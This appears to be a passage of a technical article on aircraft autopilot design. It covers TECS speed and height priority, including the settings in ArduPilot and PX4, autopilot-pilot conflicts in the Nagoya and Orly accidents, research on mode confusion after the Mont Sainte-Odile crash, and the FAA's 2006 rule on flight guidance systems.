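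Speed priority seems the better choice for a long climb, as airspeed hold was on the DC-10. Path priority lets the speed fall to the minimum and then relies on the protection to work. If that protection uses angle of attack, as NASA's did, a stuck vane like the one on the Citation in 2013 could disable it.

The choice is harder in altitude hold. With speed priority, China Airlines 006 would have started to sink from 41,000 feet once its three good engines reached their limit, before the crew had clearance to descend. With path priority, it would have stayed clear of other traffic for longer but lost the airspeed that its ailerons needed. Path priority is defensible here if a warning comes early enough for the crew to ask for a lower altitude.

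No pilots took part in the 2026 simulations, so the results can't show which arrangement pilots would understand better. The simulations also used one low-altitude flight condition and a model with its flaps apparently extended. Turbulence and wind shear were left for future work.

### The speed weight in ArduPilot and PX4

Small drones have brought TECS to many more operators. Two open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, each include a version that lets the operator set the priority between height and speed as a number from 0 to 2. ArduPilot's *TECS (Total Energy Control System) for Speed and Height Tuning Guide* calls this number TECS_SPDWEIGHT, and PX4's *Controller Diagrams* calls it FW_T_SPDWEIGHT. At 0, the autopilot uses pitch to correct only height errors. At 2, it uses pitch to correct only speed errors, which suits gliders because they have no engine to restore lost speed. At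 1, the default, it gives both errors equal weight.

They are equal in energy, which can mean a large loss of speed for a slow aircraft. A height error of Δh has the same energy as a fall in speed from V₀ to V when

g × Δh = ½(V₀² − V²)

With the default weight and a target speed of 15 m/s, a drone being 3 metres too low counts as much as it slowing to 12.9 m/s, and being 10 metres too low counts as much as slowing to 5.4 m/s. Many drones that cruise at 15 m/s stall at a speed higher than 5.4 m/s, so the default weight is a compromise between the height and speed targets and does not prevent a stall by itself.

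PX4 adds a rule based on the trim airspeed, the aircraft's normal cruising speed. At weights up to 1, the autopilot uses pitch to trade height for speed only when the aircraft is flying slower than trim, and only to get back to trim. It uses throttle alone to go faster than that. If the trim speed is 15 m/s and the operator asks for 20, but full throttle can sustain only 18, the drone holds its altitude and settles at 18 m/s. Height therefore has priority above the trim speed, while below it the weight determines the compromise between height and speed. PX4 phases this rule out as the weight goes from 1 to 2.

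When PX4 detects an underspeed, it raises the weight towards 2, even if the operator has chosen a lower one, so pitch control gives priority to speed during the recovery. ArduPilot's guide describes no equivalent change. It mentions underspeed recovery only in connection with the vertical acceleration limit, whose default of about 0.7 g allows fairly sharp pitch changes.

### Bad airspeed data and badly chosen limits

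When an airspeed sensor reads too high, both halves of the controller slow the aircraft. The total energy appears too large, so the throttle closes, and too much of that energy appears to be kinetic, so the nose rises. If the reading is 5 m/s too high, the drone may fly 5 m/s below its target, and an underspeed check that uses the same sensor will not detect the error.

If the drone has no airspeed sensor, both autopilots use a weight of 0, whatever the operator has selected. ArduPilot can estimate the airspeed from other data, but its guide usually advises against this because the estimate can be very wrong. Without an estimate, ArduPilot uses pitch only for height and calculates the throttle from the pitch it demands. The drone then has the same weakness as an airliner's plain altitude hold. Its main safeguard is a maximum pitch angle, which the operator finds by climbing at full throttle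 and checking that the aircraft keeps a safe speed.

Even with a good sensor, the operator has to enter a maximum climb rate that the drone can sustain. If the throttle stays at its maximum and the speed drops during a climb, ArduPilot's guide says to lower this rate or allow more throttle. A rate measured on a fresh battery may be too high by the end of a flight, when an electric motor has only about 80 per cent of its initial power. Fukada, Hatanaka and Hirota (2026), in *Experimental Validation of a Stepwise Automatic Determination Method for TECS Parameters*, propose having the aircraft find its pitch, climb and descent limits by flying steadily and measuring what it can sustain. This would remove some guesswork, but a limit found early in a flight would still need a margin for the battery's loss of power.

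### Use in transport aircraft

NASA's pilots liked TECS, including its full-time autothrottle, but Bruce stressed that they needed the concept explained to them so they could predict what the system would do. The FAA later supplied a generic version for a test on a production aircraft programme, where engineers substituted it for the equivalent part of a conventional autopilot with very few adjustments. Kapelius and colleagues also cite a project that used one TECS design for both a high-altitude, long-endurance aircraft and a Cessna Citation.

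Airliners have mostly kept separate systems. Kapelius and Verhalen, who work at the airliner manufacturer Embraer, still called TECS unconventional in their 2026 paper. They also wrote that modern aircraft have the duplication between autopilot, autothrottle and flight management computers that Boeing had set out to remove in 1979. The cost of replacing certified systems and retraining crews is probably a large part of why the separate systems remain. Kapelius and colleagues kept the familiar mode names in their design to preserve existing training and cockpit procedures.

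## Pilots pushing against an engaged autopilot, 1991 to 1994

A priority rule like the one in TECS doesn't cover a pilot who has enough thrust but pushes on the control wheel because he or she disagrees with the target. On the Airbus A300-600 and A310 of the early 1990s, the autopilot could respond to such a push by tilting the tail the other way. An A310 of the German airline Interflug got badly out of trim this way while approaching Moscow in February 1991. In April 1994, an A300-600 crashed at Nagoya in Japan after a similar conflict, killing 264 people. Five months later, another A310 pitched up and stalled near Paris with its autopilot off, just after its flight system had changed mode automatically.

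### The stabiliser against the elevator

On these aircraft the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, can tilt. The elevators on its rear edge make quick corrections, and the stabiliser then moves more slowly to take over any steady load. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) on the Nagoya crash, by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, says the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabiliser one degree has a much larger effect than moving the elevators one degree.

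With the autopilot engaged, one computer moved the elevators through a servo and another moved the stabiliser. A pilot who pushed hard enough mechanically uncoupled the servo from the elevators. The stabiliser stayed under automatic control, and the conflict developed like this:

1. The pilot pushes the wheel forward, and the elevators start to lower the nose.
2. The aircraft goes below the path that the autopilot is trying to fly, so the automatic trim tilts the stabiliser to raise the nose.
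3. The two surfaces largely cancel out. The aircraft hardly responds, and the pilot pushes harder.
4. The error remains, so the stabiliser keeps moving until it reaches its limit.
5. The nose rises when the pilot relaxes the push or the elevators run out of travel.

The trim behaves much like the integrals in the TECS equations, except that here the pilot is the one keeping the error alive.

The A300-600's elevators could move 15 degrees in the nose-down direction. If one degree of stabiliser were worth two of elevator (an illustrative figure), countering seven degrees of nose-up stabiliser would take 14 of those 15 degrees. Extra thrust also pushes the nose up, because the engines hang below the wings. Slowing down weakens the elevators without reducing this effect. Two Boeing 737 MAX crews were later unable to overcome repeated automatic trim commands, although their autopilots were off.

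### China Airlines 140 at Nagoya, 1994

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140 was arriving from Taipei with 271 people on board, and the first officer was flying the approach by hand. He was 26, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer System Precipitated Japan Jet Crash, Probe Finds*, and had about 1,600 flight hours, more than 1,000 of them on the A300-600R. At about 1,070 feet he triggered the go lever, which selects go-around mode. It sits under the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as a hand closing the throttle. The commission thought he had either caught it by accident or mistaken it for the autothrottle's disconnect button.

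Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above the glideslope. The captain saw what had happened and told the first officer to "disengage it". The first officer was already pushing the wheel forward to get back down to the glideslope when one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, 13 seconds after the lever was touched. Neither pilot mentioned it, and investigators couldn't establish who had done it. Whoever did it probably meant to select landing mode and let the autopilots recapture the glideslope. But the autopilots took up the flight director's current mode, as on Aeromexico's DC-10, and that mode was go-around.

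The flight recorder shows what followed:

| Seconds after go lever | Event | Stabiliser, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down | Pitch | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go lever triggered | 5.3° | 0.3° | 4.0° | 141 |
| 13 | Autopilots on | 5.3° | 3.5° | 5.3° | 145 |
| 26 | First officer still pushing | 9.5° | 6.0° | 1.8° | 141 |
| 32 | Stabiliser near its limit | 12.3° | 8.5° | 3.5° | 138 |
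| 44 | Autopilots off | 12.3° | 9.9° | 5.5° | 129 |
| 52 | Stall protection adds thrust | 12.3° | 9.9° | 8.6° | 127 |
| 66 | Captain starts a go-around | 12.3° | 14.1° | 21.5° | 135 |
| 80 | Stall | 8.1° | 11.7° | 52.2° | 87 |

For the first 13 seconds with the autopilots on, pushing against them seemed to work. The nose came down, helped by a reduction in thrust, and the aircraft began to descend. By then the stabiliser had moved more than four degrees. Its full movement of seven degrees took about 18 seconds.

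The first officer pressed the trim switch on his wheel three times during this period, but the switch had no effect with an autopilot engaged. Turning the manual trim wheel beside the throttles would have disconnected the automatic trim. The captain told him twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The landing mode button could not cancel that mode directly. The crew first had to select both another vertical mode and another lateral one. The commission inferred that someone had pressed only the landing button.

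When the first officer disconnected the autopilots, at about 700 feet, the stabiliser stayed where it was. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. Eight seconds after the disconnection, the angle of attack passed 11.5 degrees and triggered the alpha floor, a stall protection that applies maximum thrust. With the stabiliser so far nose-up, the thrust raised the nose further. The captain took over, pushed the wheel fully forward and briefly pulled back the throttles, but the aircraft began to climb. He then gave up the landing and advanced the throttles again. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled, reached about 1,730 feet and hit the ground beside the runway, 100 seconds after the first officer touched the lever. Seven passengers survived, all with serious injuries.

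The Los Angeles Times described a battle between an inexperienced co-pilot and a computer, which is fair for the 31 seconds when the autopilots were on. For the last 56 seconds the autopilots were off, and the crew were struggling with the trim left by that conflict, apparently without ever knowing about it. The captain needed to trim nose-down continuously for several seconds, but he did so only in short bursts.

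### How much was the crew's fault

Either pilot could have pressed the disconnect button straight away. They could also have accepted the go-around, which the autopilots were flying as that mode requires. Letting go of the wheel early would probably have let the aircraft climb safely. The captain knew which mode was active and said so three times. The commission criticised his late takeover and the pilots' poor understanding of the automatic system.

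It was reasonable for a pilot to believe that he could override an engaged autopilot by pushing against it. The A300-600R had a supervisory override that allowed this while the autopilot was capturing a glideslope or a radio course. The captain had also flown 747s, and the commission thought this experience might have encouraged the same belief. The operating manual described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot. It instructed pilots not to use the override when the autopilot was working normally, but gave no criteria for telling the two situations apart.

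The aircraft also gave very little sign that the stabiliser was moving. In manual flight, a sound called the "whooler" accompanied sustained electric trimming. Airbus had originally designed it to sound in automatic flight too. British regulators asked for less of it during the last moments of automatic landings, and Airbus responded by removing it whenever the autopilot was in command. The only remaining signs of stabiliser movement were an indicator and two turning wheels on the centre pedestal, in a dark cockpit where both pilots were busy. The crew pushed because of poor understanding, but the missing warning was at least as important a reason that they kept pushing.

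### Why the warning from Moscow did not suffice

The Interflug A310 incident on 11 February 1991 also began with a switch to go-around mode. The crew used the control wheel to oppose the automatic system, which left the stabiliser far out of trim, and the aircraft's attitude then changed too quickly for them to work out why. It was the third such incident on Airbus aircraft. The first, in March 1985, involved an A300-600 in altitude hold, and the second, in January 1989, involved an A300B4 in go-around mode at Helsinki.

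Airbus had responded to the 1985 incident with a function that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with more than 15 kilograms-force (about 147 newtons). French regulators approved it in 1988. The function did not work in go-around mode, or in the final part of an automatic landing below 400 feet. The Helsinki and Moscow incidents both happened in go-around mode. After the Helsinki incident, Airbus added a caution to the manual, but published it only a month before the Moscow incident.

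In June 1993, more than two years after Moscow, Airbus offered a modification that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. The Nagoya aircraft had the earlier function from the factory but lacked this one. The commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the extreme trim. Several things had kept it off the aircraft:

- Airbus classed the modification as "Recommended" and did not clearly explain the incidents behind it.
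- The French authority did not make it compulsory.
- China Airlines decided to modify each flight control computer when it next went for repair. It had sent eight for repair in 1992, so this may have looked like a short wait, but none went between the bulletin's issue and the crash.

After the accident, Taiwan's authorities ordered the work done promptly, and the airline finished it in about four months. The airline could have done it before the accident if anyone had treated it as urgent.

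The pilots' training also had gaps. China Airlines used a report on the Moscow incident to train its crews, but neither of the Nagoya pilots was flying the A300-600R at the time. The captain's simulator course in 1992 followed an old checklist with no exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around. The first officer's instructor had a newer checklist and marked the exercise complete, but the commission could not determine what it involved. Even a well-taught exercise might not have been enough for a pilot who didn't realise the autopilot was on.

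### Tarom 381 at Orly, 1994

The automation made a different mistake possible on 24 September 1994 on Tarom Flight 381, an A310 flying from Bucharest to Paris Orly with 186 people on board. The aircraft was high and fast on its approach. The captain disconnected the autopilots when they did not capture the glideslope, and flew by hand with the autothrottle still on. *Report on the incident on 24 September 1994 during approach to Orly*, by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), traces what followed to a speed protection that worked only in vertical speed mode, which the flight director was in.

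If the speed reached its permitted maximum in a descent, the protection switched the system to level change mode. Like the Citation's flight level change mode, this mode holds speed with pitch. It sets the engines to maximum if the selected altitude is above the aircraft and to idle if it is below. The first officer had already selected 4,000 feet in case of a go-around, and the aircraft was at about 1,700 feet, so the switch commanded maximum thrust.

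At 195 knots the captain asked for more flap. Moving the flap lever immediately lowered the maximum speed from 210 to 195 knots, and the aircraft exceeded the new limit by two knots for two seconds. The overspeed protection then switched the system to level change mode, and the autothrottle began to advance the throttles for a climb. BEA noted that the autopilot, had it been engaged, would also have raised the nose.

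The mode display changed and a button lit up, but neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA objected to the name "level change" because it describes what the system is doing but doesn't indicate to pilots that speed protection has activated.

The extra thrust was still manageable. The throttle levers moved only about a degree per second, and the captain kept the aircraft descending, then pulled the levers back to idle. Within a second or so, the stabiliser began moving from 3.9 to 13 degrees nose-up, over about ten seconds. The autopilot was off, so it was not responsible this time. The stabiliser moved at the fastest rate available from the pilots' trim switches, and the whooler, which sounded only for a pilot's command, sounded throughout.

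BEA thought the captain had probably pressed the trim switch by accident. He had done most of his flying on the BAC One-Eleven, which had its autopilot disconnect button in the same place, so he may have been trying to disconnect an autopilot that was already off. He later pressed the real disconnect button many times, which supports this explanation but does not prove it.

The captain said, "Hey, it's doing a go around." A moment later, as the stabiliser neared its limit, he again moved the throttles by hand, taking them from idle to maximum in two seconds. The nose rose to 60 degrees, and the aircraft reached 4,100 feet with a recorded speed of 35 knots. It stalled, rolled steeply left and right, and dived. The crew regained control about 800 feet above the ground and landed without injuries.

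The recovery used more than 3,000 feet. The Nagoya aircraft peaked at about 1,800 feet above the ground, so its crew probably could not have recovered once it had stalled, though they might have been able to earlier. If the A300-600 could trim as fast as the A310 did at Orly, 0.9 degrees per second, holding the switch would have undone the seven degrees in about eight seconds. The same amount of time passed between the first officer disconnecting the autopilots and the alpha floor adding thrust.

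At Nagoya the autopilot kept its target and opposed the pilots' inputs. At Orly the system changed its target without making the reason clear, and the captain seems to have fought an autopilot that wasn't flying the aircraft. Either behaviour can lead to an upset, but the case against the automation is weaker at Orly because the captain's own trim and thrust inputs made the aircraft uncontrollable, although the mode change had confused him.

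### Disconnect or yield

An autopilot can resolve a conflict with the pilot by disconnecting when the pilot applies enough force, which also stops the automatic trim. After Nagoya, the NTSB recommended this for the A300 and A310 at any altitude and in any mode. In January 1995, BEA listed seven events, including Moscow, Nagoya and Orly, and called for pilots to have priority over automatic systems in all circumstances. It suggested disconnection, a clear warning of the conflict, or both.

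The main objection to an autopilot that disconnects when a pilot pushes on the control column is that a pilot may disconnect it by accident, for instance by knocking the column while moving in the seat. An unexpected disconnection is most dangerous close to the ground in fog, when the crew may be relying on an automatic landing. Disconnection also removes whatever correction the autopilot was holding, as happened on China Airlines 006 in 1985. A higher force threshold makes accidental disconnection less likely, but it lets a pilot push for longer against an autopilot that may still be trimming the other way.

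The alternative is for the autopilot to yield while it stays engaged, as in a supervisory override. The pilot can then make a brief correction or overpower a faulty servo, and a knock on the column does no lasting harm. But the autopilot returns to its old target when the pilot lets go. On the A300-600 it yielded only partly, because the pilot's push freed the elevators but left the stabiliser under automatic control. An autopilot that yields should therefore at least stop trimming while the pilot is pushing against it. The commission asked for a similar function, to prevent a prolonged override from driving the stabiliser out of trim.

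A warning helps with either design but is not enough by itself. At Orly, the whooler sounded for ten seconds and neither pilot reacted.

For most of a flight, the autopilot should disconnect under a sustained push, because a pilot pushing that hard has usually stopped wanting its target. Disconnection needs a loud warning and a force threshold too high to reach by accident. Near the ground, the choice between disconnecting and yielding is closer, and the 1993 modification still left the old override in place below 400 feet. The commission warned that a pilot holding the nose down in a go-around from very low height could drive the stabiliser nose-up, as the Nagoya crew had. An autopilot that yielded to the pilot and stopped trimming would remove that hazard without the risk of an accidental disconnection. US regulators addressed override in their 2006 rule for new airliners.

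## Why crews misread which quantity is held: research from 1992 to 2002

A pilot who misreads which quantity the autopilot is holding has no reason to override it. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its autopilot was holding a descent rate about four times what the approach required. The most likely explanations included mode confusion, in which a pilot believes one mode is active when another is. Over the next ten years, researchers surveyed pilots, tested them in simulators and wrote programs that searched autopilot logic for sequences likely to mislead pilots.

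### Two meanings of 33

Flight 148 was approaching at night in cloud, on a procedure without a glideslope, so the crew had to set the descent themselves. The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees. The A320's autopilot could hold an angle directly in flight path angle mode, which no earlier aircraft had. It also had a vertical speed mode. A button in the middle of the autopilot panel switched between the two modes, but one knob further to the right set the target for both, and one window displayed it.

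In flight path angle mode, a target of 3.3 degrees down appeared as −3.3. In vertical speed mode, the window left off the last two zeros, so −33 meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The angle and the rate are related by

descent rate = groundspeed × tan(descent angle)

At 140 knots, which is about 14,200 feet per minute, the two settings compare as follows:

| Window | Mode | Descent rate | Angle | Height lost in 45 seconds |
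|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.3 | Flight path angle | 820 ft/min | 3.3° | 620 ft |
| −33 | Vertical speed | 3,300 ft/min | 13° | 2,480 ft |

According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the aircraft began descending from 5,000 feet and hit the mountain at 2,620 feet about 45 seconds later. At the normal descent rate, it would still have been at about 4,400 feet.

The crew had some clues. The window showed the active mode, but in letters a third the height of the digits. Airbus taught pilots to check every selection on the main flight display, which showed the active mode and the targets for heading, altitude and speed, but not the target for vertical speed or flight path angle. The aircraft was also gaining speed with its engines at idle, as in the steep descent calculated earlier for a hypothetical airliner. The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, apparently without asking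 why the speed was rising.

Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and were concentrating on lining up with the runway. Air Inter had not fitted a ground proximity warning system, and French rules did not require one.

### How sure the investigators were

The flight recorders did not store which of the two modes was active. Investigators therefore simulated the last turn and the start of the descent in each mode and compared the results with the recorded flight path. They also looked for the small jolt that a change of mode during the turn would have caused, and found none. They concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode throughout.

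The reason for the 3,300 feet per minute is less certain. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) keeps three hypotheses:

- The crew thought flight path angle mode was active. They had forgotten to switch modes, or had pressed an identical button near the knob that changed the altitude units. The commission called this "quite probable".
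- The crew knew that vertical speed mode was active, but the captain dialled in "33" because he remembered it from the briefing. The commission called this "quite probable" too.
- The panel had a fault, in the mode button or in the value it sent to the autopilot. The commission called this "not very probable".

Only the first hypothesis is mode confusion in the strict sense. The FAA describes the mode error more firmly than the original does, writing that investigators found it "highly probable". The criticism of the display applies under either of the first two hypotheses, because in both the captain saw the digits he expected.

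The commission estimated that crews made a mode error of this kind and failed to notice it for some time about once every 100,000 flight hours. A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, so that rate would mean about 14 such errors. Over the same period, operators had found only one panel that corrupted its target value.

Investigators also found at least two earlier incidents in which crews confused the two modes. Neither Airbus nor the certification authorities had known about them. One airline had already banned its crews from using flight path angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training.

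In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the commission asked for an unambiguous number in the window and for the vertical target to appear on the main flight display. The window now shows −3300 for the same descent, which helps with either human error because a pilot who dials in the briefed number without looking at the mode sees four digits instead of the expected two.

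### What pilots knew about their modes

The Air Inter crew were new to their aircraft, but research on the Boeing 737-300 shows that experienced crews also had gaps in their knowledge. For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods sent 887 pilots at one airline a questionnaire about surprises from the flight management system, the computers that plan and fly the route. Of the 135 who replied, 45 per cent agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand.

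The pilots reported 28 mode changes they had not commanded. In most of these, the system switched from vertical speed mode to level change mode because an excessive climb or descent rate had taken the airspeed out of range. This kind of speed protection would have saved Aeromexico 945, but pilots said it could change the climb rate sharply without warning.

Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to answer. The survey is therefore better evidence of what confuses pilots than of how many are confused.

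A simulator study gave more direct evidence. Twenty pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in aircraft with electronic displays, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers built in route changes, equipment failures and unexpected clearances, and asked the pilots questions at quiet moments.

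Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up an approach. They did much worse when they had to predict what a mode would do:

| Task or question | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the mode displays during the take-off roll | 5 gave both, 12 gave one, 3 gave neither |
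| Say when go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew the height |
| Leave approach mode after capturing the glideslope | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| Say what happens if the climb rate in vertical speed mode is too high | 11 did not know |

In the first task, pulling the throttles back is not enough, because below 64 knots the autothrottle pushes them forward again. In the fourth task, six pilots thought pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode. The Nagoya crew seem to have made a similar mistake when they tried to leave go-around mode with the landing button.

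Most of these results come from pilots' answers to questions, and a pilot who answers wrongly might still notice the mode change in flight. However, when the researchers in this study made the glideslope signal fail, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the glideslope indication had disappeared.

### The FAA's 1996 report

After Nagoya, the FAA set up a team, including specialists from NASA and the European authorities, to study how crews and automation worked together on airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), describes poor awareness of modes as a "universal message of concern" about every aircraft in the study. The team drew on accident and incident reports, published research and interviews with airlines, manufacturers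 and pilots' associations, and ran no experiments of its own.

The team objected to treating each accident as a separate fault in one design or one crew, though it accepted that highly automated airliners had a better safety record than the previous generation. Airlines and manufacturers did not share enough of what they learned from aircraft in service, as the unreported incidents before Air Inter 148 had shown. Certification rules covered crew workload but did little to address whether a design made mistakes more likely. Designers and regulators often knew too little about human performance, and pilots often knew too little about the automation.

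Hansard (1997), the record of the UK Parliament, gives the number of recommendations as 51. Two of them directly concern autopilots that hold a fixed target. One was that the FAA should require airlines' manuals to explain when an autopilot or autothrottle would disengage or revert to another mode, which would help pilots predict its behaviour. The other was that the FAA should review the autopilots of all large airliners for their potential to bring an aircraft to a hazardous energy state, such as a very low airspeed. That review could lead to changes in how the autopilots behave.

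### An altitude capture that disappeared

Confusing autopilot behaviour is difficult to find in a review because it may appear only after a particular sequence of events. *Oops, It Didn't Arm* (1995), by Everett Palmer of NASA, describes a well-known example from a simulator of the MD-88, a twin-engined airliner.

The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach, and air traffic control cleared them to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet as the target altitude, which armed altitude capture, the mode that gradually levels the aircraft off at the end of a climb. He climbed in vertical speed mode and then selected airspeed hold. About three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to switch to altitude capture. Almost immediately, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical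 speed mode and cancelled the planned level-off. The aircraft climbed to about 5,500 feet.

Altitude capture had armed and begun, but the captain cancelled it by turning the wheel. He thought it had never armed. If he had turned the wheel a few seconds earlier, capture would have stayed armed and the aircraft would have levelled off. At 4,000 feet per minute, an aircraft covers the last 1,000 feet to its target altitude in 15 seconds, so he had little time to discover what had happened.

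### Searching for disagreements

A computer can find this sequence if someone first describes the autopilot as a state machine, which lists the conditions the autopilot can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A second, simpler state machine describes how the pilot thinks the autopilot works. Its only rule in this example is that the aircraft will level off at a new altitude after the pilot sets it, whichever pitch mode is active. The two machines agree as long as, whenever the pilot expects a level-off, altitude capture is armed or active or the autopilot is already holding the altitude.

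| Event | Autopilot's pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects level-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sets 5,000 ft and a climb rate | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects airspeed hold | Airspeed hold | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 ft | Altitude capture | No | Yes |
| Pilot turns vertical speed wheel | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

The last row breaks the agreement. A program called a model checker finds such rows by brute force:

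1. It starts from a condition in which the two machines agree.
2. It applies every event that could happen next to both machines.
3. It records each new combination of conditions and tests it for agreement.
4. It repeats this from every new combination until it finds a disagreement or runs out of new combinations.

If the program finds a disagreement, it prints the events that led there. If it checks every combination without finding one, the two machines, as the analyst has written them, can never disagree. This example has four pitch modes (including altitude hold), capture armed or not, and a level-off expected or not, so there are at most 16 combinations, few enough for a person to check. Adding 20 more on-off settings would raise the maximum to nearly 17 million.

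John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used a model checker in this way and reproduced the MD-88 sequence. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues had searched a formal specification of the autopilot for features that tend to mislead people. One was the indirect mode change, such as the switch to altitude capture, which happens without a direct command from the pilot.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann also modelled the display. In *Pilot autopilot interaction*, they ask whether the information a pilot has about the autopilot, and the way it is displayed, are enough for the pilot to do the job reliably. If two internal conditions look the same but turning a knob has a different result in each, even an attentive pilot can't predict the result.

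Altitude capture on the MD-88 would pass that check with a model of a fully informed pilot, because the display did change when capture began. It fails only if the model leaves out the rule about the wheel. The result depends on what the analyst assumes pilots know, and an analyst who models a perfect pilot will miss many real problems. Studies like Sarter and Woods's can supply better assumptions. For example, 11 of their 20 pilots could not describe the reversion from vertical speed mode, so it would be sensible to leave that reversion out of the pilot model and see what problems the check reveals.

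The method is also weaker on slips. An analyst could represent Air Inter 148 by letting the pilot forget to press the mode button, but a checker that allows every possible lapse will report more disagreements than anyone can fix. It also cannot rank them, because it has no data on how often pilots make each mistake.

Fixing even a clear fault that the checker finds may have a drawback. The MD-88's designers could have kept capture armed after the captain turned the wheel. The aircraft was already close to its target altitude, so the autopilot would probably have gone straight back to capture and discarded his new climb rate. That seems better here, because a pilot who no longer wants to level off can set a different altitude, but it removes one way of overriding the autopilot.

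### Training, complexity or displays

Researchers have blamed mode confusion on inadequate training, too many interacting modes and poor displays. The evidence that training is to blame comes partly from differences between experienced and inexperienced pilots. All six trainees in Sarter and Woods's simulator study failed the question about an excessive climb rate, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots. In the survey, 51 per cent of pilots with under 1,200 hours on the 737-300 agreed that there were modes or features they did not understand, while 67 per cent of those with more hours disagreed.

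However, the two groups in the simulator differed clearly on only three tasks, so many pilots with about 1,000 hours still could not predict what the system would do. Sarter and Woods thought the courses they had observed relied too much on set procedures for particular tasks, and wanted pilots to learn how the parts of the system worked together. Such training could plausibly help, but they did not test it.

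The evidence that complexity causes confusion is that pilots managed standard tasks well and had most trouble when modes interacted or something unusual happened. The survey's 63 reports on vertical navigation, in which the computer manages a whole climb or descent, also fit this explanation. Many pilots said they could not picture the computer's target path. But neither study compared systems with fewer and more modes, so they can't show how much confusion a simpler design would remove.

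Display design is the explanation with the most direct experimental support. The Air Inter commission calculated that a pilot could read a new mode name only when looking within about two degrees of it. A box appeared around the name for ten seconds after each change, but a pilot studying the navigation display could miss it. At Orly in 1994, neither pilot mentioned the mode change shown on the display.

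In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter used vibrations on the wrist to alert pilots in a simulator to mode changes the pilots had not commanded. The pilots noticed more of the changes, and noticed them sooner, than with the visual display alone, and they did no worse on their other visual tasks. But a vibration can't show what the new mode will do, so it would help least with the gaps in knowledge that Sarter and Woods had found.

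These explanations apply to different errors. The obvious remedy for the Air Inter window is a clearer number, and training could teach pilots to disconnect the autothrottle when they abandon a take-off. For the MD-88, changing the logic seems better than either, because the pilot would not have to notice a new mode and remember an exception within a few seconds.

Designs and training had improved by 2006, but the Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported that the FAA and an industry safety team were starting a new study of "persistent problems". The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) delivered its 29 findings and 18 recommendations two months after Asiana 214 crashed. The pilots of that flight had misunderstood what their autothrottle was doing.

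## The 2006 US rule on override and speed protection

On 11 April 2006, the FAA published a new version of section 25.1329, the US rule for autopilots on large aircraft. The old version covered only the autopilot, and the FAA's guidance on it dated from 1968. The new version also covers the flight director and the autothrottle. It requires protection against unsafe speeds, and it requires that the autopilot not create a hazard when a pilot pushes on the controls to override it. *Flight guidance system*, the section's page in the online US federal code (eCFR), still had the 2006 text in June 2026.

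The proposal for the rule, the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), traces it to the 1996 study of crews and automation that followed the Nagoya crash. It also cites two American Airlines accidents. In 1995 an MD-80 descended too low on approach and clipped some trees, and in 1996 an MD-11 pitched up sharply as its captain took over from the autopilot. The other flights in this table had problems of the kind that each clause addresses, though the FAA does not name them:

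| Clause | What it requires | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| a | Quick disconnect controls on both control wheels and on the thrust levers | Pilots having to move their hands to disconnect the autothrottle when busy |
| c, d, e | No large jolt when the system switches modes or disconnects | MD-11, 1996; China Airlines 006, 1985 |
| h | Protection against unsafe speeds | Aeromexico 945, 1979 |
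| i | Display of current and armed modes, transitions and reversions | Tarom 381, 1994 |
| j, k | A warning when the autopilot disconnects and a caution when the autothrottle does | Pilots expecting a disconnected system to keep working |
| l, m | No hazard when a pilot applies force to the controls or thrust levers | China Airlines 140 at Nagoya, 1994 |

Advisory circular 25.1329-1C describes ways to comply. It is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another method.

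### Disconnecting and switching modes

Under clause (a), a pilot with one hand on the control wheel and the other on the thrust levers must be able to disconnect either the autopilot or the autothrottle. The FAA's circular adds that pilots should be able to find the autopilot's disconnect button without looking. It also says that pilots changing aircraft types have confused the go-around button with the autothrottle's disconnect button, as may have happened at Nagoya.

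A disconnect button can fail, so clause (b) requires the manufacturer to assess the consequences. If the manufacturer claims that pilots could still land by hand with the autopilot engaged, the FAA wants a flight test to demonstrate this.

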